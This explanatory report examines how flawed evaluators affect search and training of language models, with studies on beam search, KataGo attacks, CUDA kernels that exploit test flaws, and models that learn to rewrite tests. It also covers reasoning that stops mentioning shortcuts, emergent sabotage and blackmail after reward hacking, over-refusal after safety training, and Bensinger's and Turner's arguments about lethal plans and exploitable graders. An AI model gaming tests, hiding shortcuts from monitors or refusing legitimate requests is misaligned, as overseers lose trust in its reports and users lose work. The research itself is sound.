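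They compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, from 1 to 32. On GSM8K, search with the process verifier led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, but it had fallen behind by the time each method had produced 16 solutions, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome verifier at four solutions. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. For the last two rows, the researchers left problems of the tested level out of the training data.

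| Test problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
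| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favors search, because for each finished solution beam search drew eight candidates at every step, while repeated sampling drew one. Search still lost at 32 solutions, despite generating several times as much text. Drawing more candidates per step, with b fixed at eight, didn't help and sometimes lowered coverage. The process verifier's poor results may be partly due to its training labels, which the researchers found noisy and incomplete.

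In best-of-n, the evaluator can't affect coverage, but here it lowered coverage by pruning partial solutions that the generator could have finished. Measuring the evaluator's share of the failures as coverage minus success would therefore wrongly attribute the failures caused by this pruning to the generator.

### Dividing the failures between generation and selection

Yu, Li and Wang examined every failed search guided by the outcome verifier at K = 64 and b = 8. They called a partial solution valid if the generator, starting from it, reached the right answer at least once in 4 tries on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. They attributed a failure to generation if some round produced no valid candidate, and to selection if a round produced valid candidates but the verifier kept none.

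| Problems | Generator | Failures at generation | Failures at selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeekMath | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeekMath | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH | Mistral | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Level 4, not in training | DeepSeekMath | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Level 5, not in training | DeepSeekMath | 18.8% | 81.2% |

These shares depend heavily on how "valid" is defined. A sound partial solution that the generator finishes correctly 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of passing the test with 16 tries, and 4% with four. When it fails, the generator looks worse. If a flawed partial solution passes because it reaches the right answer by luck, the verifier looks worse.

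On hard problems, the definition may attribute many more failures to the verifier. With 64 candidates and 16 tries each, a round counts as containing a valid candidate if any of the generator's 1,024 attempts succeeds. Suppose the generator solves a problem once in 500 attempts, whichever first step it takes. The first round will then contain a valid candidate 87% of the time, and if the verifier doesn't keep one, the failure counts as a selection error. But if only one of the 64 candidates is valid, a random choice of eight would keep it 12.5% of the time. Most of the selection failures occurred in rounds where valid candidates were rare.

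The 77% to 89% is therefore not the share of failures that a perfect verifier would have prevented. If the verifier had kept the valid candidate, the generator might still have failed to finish it. A search that drops its last valid candidate will also usually have none in the next round, so it can meet both definitions. Because the shares add up to 100%, the researchers presumably counted whichever failure came first.

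They attributed failures only for the outcome verifier. They expected generation failures to be similar with the process verifier because generation and selection are independent stages. That independence holds only within a round, because the second round's candidates continue whatever the verifier kept in the first.

Stronger evidence against the verifier comes from a test that replaced its ranking with the weighted random choice used in soft best-of-n. In the most random version, if scores run from 0 to 1, the top candidate is at most 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the bottom one. This nearly uniform choice kept a valid candidate more often than the ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each set of unfamiliar problems. One possible reason is that the verifier's eight top-ranked candidates often shared a mistaken idea. The researchers didn't rerun whole searches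 this way, so the test doesn't show how many more problems those searches would have solved.

### Newer verifiers and open-ended tasks

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the process verifier published for it. Over 23 mathematics problem sets, best-of-8 solved 72.7%, beam search about 72% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were within the noise, but the searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent solutions was right for 79.8% of problems. A search that always continued the highest-scoring partial solution in its tree solved only 46%.

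The verifier was least accurate at the early steps, where guided search depends on it most. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The verifier was also less accurate on kinds of problems that weren't in its training data. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that relying on intermediate scores hurts search, while best-of-n can use the score of the complete solution.

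Beam search clearly beat best-of-64 in the comparison on competition mathematics described earlier. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a model judge to steer beam search on open-ended questions, and larger budgets improved the answers in every setting. But with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, guided search did worse than a single direct answer, particularly at small budgets. Yu, Li and Wang found nearly the reverse pattern, but they counted the problems for which the search produced any right answer, while the 2026 study scored the answer the system finally chose. All these generators are small, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

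Unlike these studies, Qiu and colleagues counted harmful outputs, in the test where more attacks succeeded against beam search and tree search than against best-of-n. They attribute this result partly to the computation needed to score each step and partly to safety questions being open-ended, with no fixed answer for a search to converge on.

### Deeper search and the attacks on Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go offer a longer test of whether more search corrects a bad evaluator. KataGo, the strongest open one, has a neural network that gives each possible move a probability, which serves as the prior, and estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring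 of stones, then captures it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Deeper search reduced KataGo's weakness to the attacker but did not remove it. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, while the attacker loses to human amateurs. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

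The evaluator was wrong in these games. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% until late in the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. As with the disk-cleaning script, visits can't correct a value that is wrong throughout the part of the tree they reach. Deeper search helps when it reaches positions where the danger is obvious. The win rates don't show whether KataGo's prior also gave too little probability to the moves that would have prevented the capture.

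KataGo's developer later added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new attacker that still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive attackers, and the last attacker won 42% of games at the same number of visits. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. A different attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, won 91% of games at 512 visits but weakened much more as the search deepened. Search can therefore compensate for some errors more than others.

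### A program search that exploited its own tests

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the company's claims. One of them found that some kernels used a flaw in how the test program handled memory to avoid the check for correct results (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI confirmed this and said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

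*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the revised system, in which scores feed back into proposals. In each round, several language models receive up to five earlier kernels that passed the tests, ordered from slowest to fastest, and write eight new ones. Model judges choose four of these to run on real hardware, and the results join the archive that supplies examples for later prompts. If a kernel passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests, it can appear in the next prompt as the fastest example, and the generator may copy it. Repairing the tests wouldn't undo this unless the developers also rescored the archive.

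When the researchers excluded tasks with known flaws, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. Some of the excluded results came from programs that were correct for their task. In one task, the kernel had to apply softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, to a list with a single entry. The answer is always 1, so a kernel that wrote in the 1 directly ran 124 times as fast as the standard code. The benchmark was at fault for counting this as progress in writing kernels.

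The new benchmark tests each kernel with several starting conditions and input settings. Kernels for two simple operations still performed worse on input sizes that the search hadn't used. Lange and colleagues also tuned the model judges' instructions using examples of failed compilation, bad memory access and inaccurate results. The judges raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for one class of operations. However, those figures concern ordinary mistakes and don't show whether the judges would catch a kernel that exploits the tests.

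## When training carries the evaluator's flaws into the generator

In the search for faster CUDA kernels, developers could remove a cheating kernel from later prompts by deleting it from the archive. The effects of training are harder to remove because training changes the generator's weights. If developers train a model on outputs that a flawed evaluator picked, the model may keep producing such outputs long after they replace the evaluator.

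### From selected outputs to training data

Best-of-n distillation trains the generator to produce answers in a single draw like those that best-of-n would have picked. Repeated filtering instead trains it on every answer that passes a filter, then repeats the process with the new generator.

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, often eight, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

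*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that reinforcement learning and best-of-n are closely related mathematically. When a developer penalizes divergence from the original generator with strength β, reinforcement learning at its optimum multiplies each answer's probability by an amount proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If no two answers tie, best-of-n does the same with β = 1/(n − 1) and log u as the reward, where u is the share of the generator's answers that score lower. A weaker penalty therefore acts like a larger n. But best-of-n can raise an answer's probability at most n-fold, while reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward has no such limit. At β = 0.1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 22,000-fold.

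### Three rounds of best-of-4

Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are harmful and the evaluator always ranks them above harmless ones. The developer retrains the generator until its single draws have the same distribution as its old best-of-4 outputs. The new generator is harmful 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of the time. In the second round, all four draws are harmless with probability (0.99⁴)⁴ = 0.99¹⁶, so the best-of-4 output is harmful 14.9% of the time.

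| Rounds of retraining | Same as this selection from the original generator | Harmful share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One draw | 1% |
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 3.9% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 14.9% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 47% |

In general, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᴹ. Sessa and colleagues use this fact to get the benefits of a large n with less compute, by repeating rounds with n as small as two. But after three rounds, a developer who keeps n at four as a precaution has selected as strongly as best-of-64. A fourth round would bring the harmful share to 92%.

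Training copies the winners only approximately. A model trained to imitate them tends to spread its probability over all of them, and sometimes over other outputs too, while a model trained to write only likely winners may settle on a few. Rare harmful outputs could then disappear or become common, depending on which winners those are. Sessa and colleagues combine the two objectives to limit both problems.

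### Replacing the evaluator afterwards

Suppose the developer discovers the flaw after the third round and installs a better evaluator. The table compares what users would get from the original generator and from the retrained one.

| Evaluator at deployment | Harm with the original generator | Harm with the retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| None, one draw | 1% | 47% |
| Filter that passes 10% of harmful and 90% of harmless outputs | 0.11% | 9.1% |
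| Perfect ranker, best-of-4 | 1 in 100 million | 5.1% |

A developer who investigated the finished system would rightly blame the generator, but the fault began in the evaluator. If the old evaluator is still used in training, the next model will probably acquire the same fault. Swapping components in the finished system shows where the fault is now, but to find out where it began, a developer has to train the original generator again with a different evaluator.

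In this ideal case, the harm is also reversible. If the developer switches to the perfect ranker and keeps retraining on best-of-4 outputs, the harmful share falls from 47% to 5.1% in one round and to about seven in a million in the next. Real evaluators, unlike the perfect ranker, may not recognise the harm that the first evaluator taught the generator.

### Errors that fade, persist or grow

Training reinforces a scoring error when the generator can learn to produce the outputs that trigger it. Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are harmful, and a filter passes every harmless output and a tenth of the harmful ones. The developer then retrains the generator to match the accepted outputs. The table shows the harmful share of the retrained generator's outputs under three versions of the filter's errors.

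| Rounds | Filter passes harmful outputs at random | Filter always passes one kind of harmful output | As before, and a best-of-4 ranker puts that kind first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 51% |

Random errors fade because an output that passes once by chance has no advantage the next time, but errors tied to a recognisable kind of output persist. After one round, the only harmful outputs left are the kind that the filter always passes, so its pass rate for harmful outputs has risen from 10% to 100% even though the filter hasn't changed. If that kind also scores higher than harmless outputs, training makes it more common in every round. The generator has then learned to produce the outputs that the evaluator misjudges, though it need not intend to do so or know anything about the evaluator.

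The earlier bounds assume a fixed generator whose probabilities don't depend on the evaluator. Training against the evaluator breaks this assumption. In the best-of-4 example, a developer who measured a harm rate of 1% before training would use the n-fold bound to predict a best-of-4 harm rate of at most 4%. After three rounds of training, a single draw is harmful 47% of the time. The bound still holds within each round, but it has to be calculated from the harm rate at the start of that round. Training also makes earlier measurements of the evaluator's accuracy out of date.

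### Cheating that passed the filter

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced such an error from a filter into several generators. In their arithmetic puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass. A separate check against the original puzzle shows which answers are real solutions.

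OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 answers, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats. The test couldn't catch them because it relied on files that o4-mini had altered.

The researchers first trained eight open models by reinforcement learning without these examples, rewarding them for passing the test. Only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on the filtered answers and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but by the end of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models did so less than 20% of the time.

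A developer who tested these models after fine-tuning would have seen almost nothing wrong. The filtered examples seem to have made cheating just common enough for the flawed test to reward it. In a further experiment with the number of examples held at 2,000, a larger share of cheats generally led to earlier cheating.

The method of cheating is also some evidence of where the cheating came from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the filtered examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without them, always changed the puzzle's target. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only reason their methods differed.

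### Reinforcement learning against a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured whether training pushes harmful responses toward the kind that a safety judge misses. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response helps someone cause harm. Some systems use a cheap judge to settle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a stronger judge. In such a system, a harmful response that Jev confidently rated as safe would never reach the stronger judge. Before any training, Jev confidently rated as safe 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently rated a harmless one as harmful.

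The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On other prompts, the reward was higher when the model did not refuse and, in some runs, when it was helpful. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled responses as harmful or not but did not influence training.

Responses that Qwen3Guard labeled harmful but Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs with this reward, and significantly rarer in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But the harmful responses that Jev could detect usually declined faster, so the ones it missed made up a growing share of those that remained. For example, if training removes 80 of 90 detectable harmful responses and 5 of 10 undetectable ones, the undetectable ones rise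 from 10% to 33% of the total.

The result changed when the researchers rounded Jev's probability, giving full reward below 50% and none above. In both Llama runs with this reward, the harm that Jev confidently passed rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The judge was the same, so the difference came from the rounding. With rounding, all eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same reward in 92% of groups, compared with 70–75% under the original reward. In the remaining groups, the rewards differed much more than before. The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change.

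Lee and colleagues also trained Llama against WildGuard, an open safety classifier. By gpt-oss's labels, harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed became more common in both runs, significantly so in one, where they rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, and its labels showed no change in the rate of harm. If gpt-oss's labels were correct, a developer who checked the training with Qwen3Guard alone would have missed the problem.

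The study's weak point is its labels. Two people reviewed 200 responses from late in two Llama runs. In their final labels, they judged only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged to be harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. The true amount of missed harm is therefore probably much lower than the automatic counts. The trends are more reliable than the totals, but they could also mislead if training changed how often Qwen3Guard raised false alarms.

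### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning. But signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start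 there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Repeating the training with a different evaluator in this way can show where a fault began. The result supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less, but it doesn't establish that the model was trying to conceal anything, since a model could also learn to avoid certain words.

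The damage extends to evaluators that took no part in the training. A monitor that reads this model's reasoning for signs of cheating will miss more shortcuts than it would have before the training, even if the monitor is unchanged.

### Misbehaviour the evaluator never scored

Flaws in one kind of test can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with tests they could cheat. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to be aligned, none of which the coding tests had rewarded.

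Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the test cases wrong, so an honest solution would normally fail. The instructions mentioned ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. After training, they looked for misbehaviour in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

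Misbehaviour rose at about the same time as the model learned to cheat, and didn't rise in runs where it never learned to. As a control, the researchers repaired the tests and retrained the same starting model, and the resulting models misbehaved less. Since only the evaluator had changed, this is good evidence that the fault began there.

Repairing the tests worked, but so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, yet its scores for other misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same. In another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the instruction. Where the instruction does work, the evaluator's errors alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour, because the model also learns from what its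 instructions imply about cheating.

Cheating can also spread from minor to serious cases. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning a model on cheating that did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit carry over. Still, a developer who counts only the bad outputs that an evaluator accepted during training may underestimate the harm the evaluator causes.

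### When the generator and the judge share errors

A second evaluator can catch what the first one missed only if it makes different mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed before training, Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three. Adding Llama Guard as a second filter would therefore have halved the misses, while a developer who assumed independence would have expected it to cut them by about 90%.

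More capable judges did little better on the difficult cases. In the human review after training, ten responses that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one of them. This is a small sample. The two reviewers also never agreed that a response in this group was harmful, so the judges may have missed cases that people also find unclear.

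The problem can be worse when one model both writes and judges, because training then changes the judge along with the generator. Jose and Stastny saw a version of this when they trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. The model then rated its own cheating answers more favourably. If it had been the evaluator in the next round of training, it would presumably have accepted more of them. Its approval of cheating also didn't prevent wider misbehaviour. After reinforcement learning, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

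A related concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good ones from other models. How much this matters depends on the selection rule. If a judge adds half a point to everything it wrote itself, best-of-n among its own answers is unaffected, because every candidate gets the same bonus. But the bonus would lift some bad answers above a filter's threshold, and it would favour the judge's own answers in a pool from several models. Training on the winners would then teach other generators the judge's habits, including its mistakes. If the bonus is larger for the answers most typical of the judge, it also distorts the ranking of the judge's own answers.

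### Bad habits from correct scores

A generator can develop a fault during training even when the evaluator has none. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so the evaluator made no errors.

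When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on its answers. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, copying a hint that is right half the time presumably works better than guessing. The fault came from the training questions, where following the hint too often gave the right answer.

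Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a trait. For a trait that depends only on the text of an output,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

where s measures the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. In the best-of-4 example, the trait is harm, and the first round multiplies the probability of harmful outputs by 3.94. The covariance is 0.01 × (3.94 − 1), or 2.9 percentage points, which is the rise from 1% to 3.9%. The equation doesn't ask why harmful outputs gained probability, so it applies equally to a scoring error and to a coincidence in the training questions. It accounts for a change that has already happened and can't predict the next one without further assumptions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes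 a related way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Training that improved the generator

The same multiplication helps a developer when the evaluator is right. If a perfect ranker puts harmful outputs last, a single round of best-of-4 retraining cuts their share from 1% to one in 100 million. An imperfect evaluator can also help. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly against the flawed test didn't learn to cheat and became better at solving the puzzles.

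Training on Jev's probabilities made the model much safer despite Jev's blind spot. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests scored by a separate classifier, 28.7% of attacks succeeded against the original Llama model, compared with 4.0% and 15.3% in two runs after training. When the researchers also rewarded helpfulness on harmless prompts, the success rates fell to 1.7% and 3.3%, and another model judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original's slightly more than half the time.

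The results for Qwen were less favourable. Training on Jev's probabilities cut successful attacks from 24.0% to about 5%, but refusals on a set of harmless prompts that look risky rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. The reward for not refusing didn't prevent this, so the generator became safer partly by refusing legitimate requests.

Commercial models may also be cheating less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better tests during training could explain the decline, but so could different instructions or training examples.

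## Arguments about dangerous plans and exploitable graders

The studies described so far count harmful outputs from existing systems. Two arguments from 2022 and 2023 concern future systems that would write plans for goals far beyond human ability. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that the danger comes from the plans, which amounts to blaming the proposal distribution. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that it comes from a design that trains a generator to seek an evaluator's approval.

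### A random plan that works

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger defines a plan as a sequence of actions that pushes the world toward some hard-to-reach state. The goal in the example is a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Suppose someone draws a plan at random from all those that can be written in a formal language, weighted by length, and knows only that it would achieve this goal. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The argument runs as follows:

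1. Achieving such a hard goal usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
2. Whatever its goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats.
3. People's bodies, food and air are usable resources, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI.
4. Most plans that achieve the goal would therefore kill everyone.
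5. Machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans.
6. Human plans differ from random ones because of complicated machinery in the brain, which developers would have to reproduce or replace.

Points 1 to 4 describe a filter that takes random plans from the generator and passes only those that would achieve the goal. The odds formula for filters therefore applies. The table uses invented numbers and assumes in every row that one plan in a billion is lethal.

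| Source of the plans | Lethal plans that succeed | Harmless plans that succeed | Odds that a successful plan is lethal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1,000 to 1 |
| Careful engineers, goal within reach | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 million |
| Careful engineers, goal far out of reach | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹² | Even |

In the first row, successful plans are mostly lethal because a harmless random plan almost never achieves anything. Careful engineers write harmless plans that often work, so the same argument leads to a very different conclusion about their plans. Whether Bensinger's conclusion applies to a trained model depends on which row the model resembles.

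The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that training doesn't choose at random among all the networks that perform well, and that networks trained on human writing pick up at least some human-like tendencies. Evolution and learning also form a search within a search, yet human plans don't look random. Pope added that any planner can be described as sampling from some distribution, so calling its plans "random" proves nothing until someone specifies the distribution and how it differs from the human one.

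A narrower version of the argument, suggested in reply, is that a large network's plans will differ from a person's much more than two people's plans differ from each other. Bensinger doesn't think training on human text removes the problem, because a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without resembling them. Neither side had measurements of the plans such systems write.

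Even a generator whose plans are usually human-like could be dangerous if the goal is ambitious enough. In the last row of the table, the engineers write lethal plans no more often than before, but their ordinary plans almost never succeed, so half of the plans that do succeed are lethal. Bensinger makes the related point that new scientific work would take an AI outside nearly everything it encountered in training.

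This reply assumes that someone can find the successful plans. With the numbers in the last row, a developer would need to draw about 500 billion plans on average to get one that works. Nobody could try them all, so an evaluator would have to predict which would succeed, and its mistakes would matter too. A developer could also divide the goal into steps that ordinary plans can achieve, and the numbers for each step would then be closer to those in the second row.

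Bensinger's view would look weaker if models achieved harder and harder goals with plans that experts found ordinary, and the share of plans that seized unneeded resources didn't rise. Safe plans for easy goals are weak evidence because the second row also predicts them.

Bensinger called it a misconception that the danger comes from something about agents. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, disagreed and said that agents trying to achieve goals are the central worry. On Ngo's view, a system that only writes plans should be much less dangerous than an agent, whereas Bensinger's view is that its plans could still be lethal once someone carried them out. Bensinger suggests repairing the generator so that it samples from a much narrower set of plans that are still powerful enough to be useful.

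### An actor that seeks high grades

Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, set out the argument about evaluators with Garrett Baker in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). They call the generator an actor and the evaluator a grader. In their example, developers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible:

1. The developers train the actor to propose the plans that the grader scores highest, and the training works.
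2. The actor therefore wants high scores, and cares about diamonds only as a way to get them.
3. The grader overrates some plans. Among all possible plans, some overrated ones score higher than any plan that would make many diamonds.
4. A sufficiently capable actor will look for these plans and find them.
5. The developers won't be able to build a grader without such weaknesses.

If this is right, the system fails even though the actor learned exactly what the developers intended, and better training would only make the actor better at finding the grader's mistakes.

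The grader might be a panel of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years. Turner and Baker argue that some long sequence of actions would impair the panel's judgment and make it report an enormous number of diamonds. They expect the same problem with goals as simple as planting flowers, because the weakness is in the grading, not the goal. The argument also applies to a grader that is just a mathematical function from plans to scores, so the actor doesn't need a physical grader to tamper with.

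Choosing at random among the top-scoring plans might not help. Suppose persuading the grader directly takes six more fixed steps than building a second AI to do the persuading. If there are ten possible actions at each step, then a million times as many plans of a given length build the second AI as persuade the grader directly. A random choice among successful deceptions would almost always be one that creates a dangerous new system.

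In a second post, Turner reports being about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. Most of the argument depends on this premise. The attacks on KataGo support it, since a weak opponent found positions that a superhuman evaluator misjudged. But researchers trained that opponent to find such positions, and the positions came from a board game.

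FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes when a main system is likely to exploit a helper, such as a grader. The risk is higher if the helper supplies the main system's training signal or if the main system understands its own situation. It is lower if the main system pursues a goal that hardly depends on the helper's output. The risk also depends on the main system's ability and how much computation it can use to find a weakness. This suggests that a grader can be useful despite its flaws if the generator has little reason or ability to search for them.

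Some graders have no errors to exploit. If a grader gives a score of 1 to one exactly specified plan and 0 to all others, no other plan can fool it. After someone raised this case, Turner narrowed the claim to graders that must recognise good real-world plans that their designers couldn't have specified. A proof checker comes closer to a counterexample, because it recognises valid proofs that nobody could have written in advance. But it applies formal rules to proofs, and no comparable rules exist for judging a plan's effects on the world.

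The clearest evidence against Turner's fifth premise would be a grader that withstood long attacks from an equally capable actor while judging open-ended plans whose real results people could check. A grader that held up only against actors that weren't trying to fool it would not be enough.

### Wanting high scores and using them

Turner objects to only some uses of an evaluator. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation. If their only aim in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, they would be seeking an evaluation, which Turner and Baker call "grader optimization."

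They illustrate the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about hard work, and in the other, he cares only about plans she would rate as hard-working. At first both boys study. Later the boy who wants high ratings realises his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves spending time near the gym, so he starts choosing such plans. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors to exploit, while the boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for any.

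The same difference appears when two agents compare these plans:

| Plan | Diamonds the agent expects | Score the agent expects the grader to give |
|---|---|---|
| Build a diamond factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Show the grader a pattern that confuses it | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Two agents can both have an evaluator but use it to estimate different things. An agent that uses its evaluation to get diamonds builds the factory, while an agent that wants high scores shows the grader the pattern.

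In a later post, Turner sketches a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, samples five possible changes from a generative model, predicts the outcome of each, and accepts the first one predicted to lead to more diamonds. It then repeats the process. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that the loop seems to exist only to raise the output of the program's diamond evaluator, which looks like the design Turner had warned against. Turner replied that the program would be a grader optimizer only if it rated plans by the evaluation they would receive rather than by the diamonds they would produce.

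This answer separates the two motives but leaves the diamond evaluator's errors in place. As in beam search, picking the top score favours overrated options, but a small search limits the overrating. Among equally good plans, the evaluator overrates the best-scoring of five by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the best-scoring of a million by about 4.9. Turner's program keeps searching until it finds no further improvement, so errors can accumulate.

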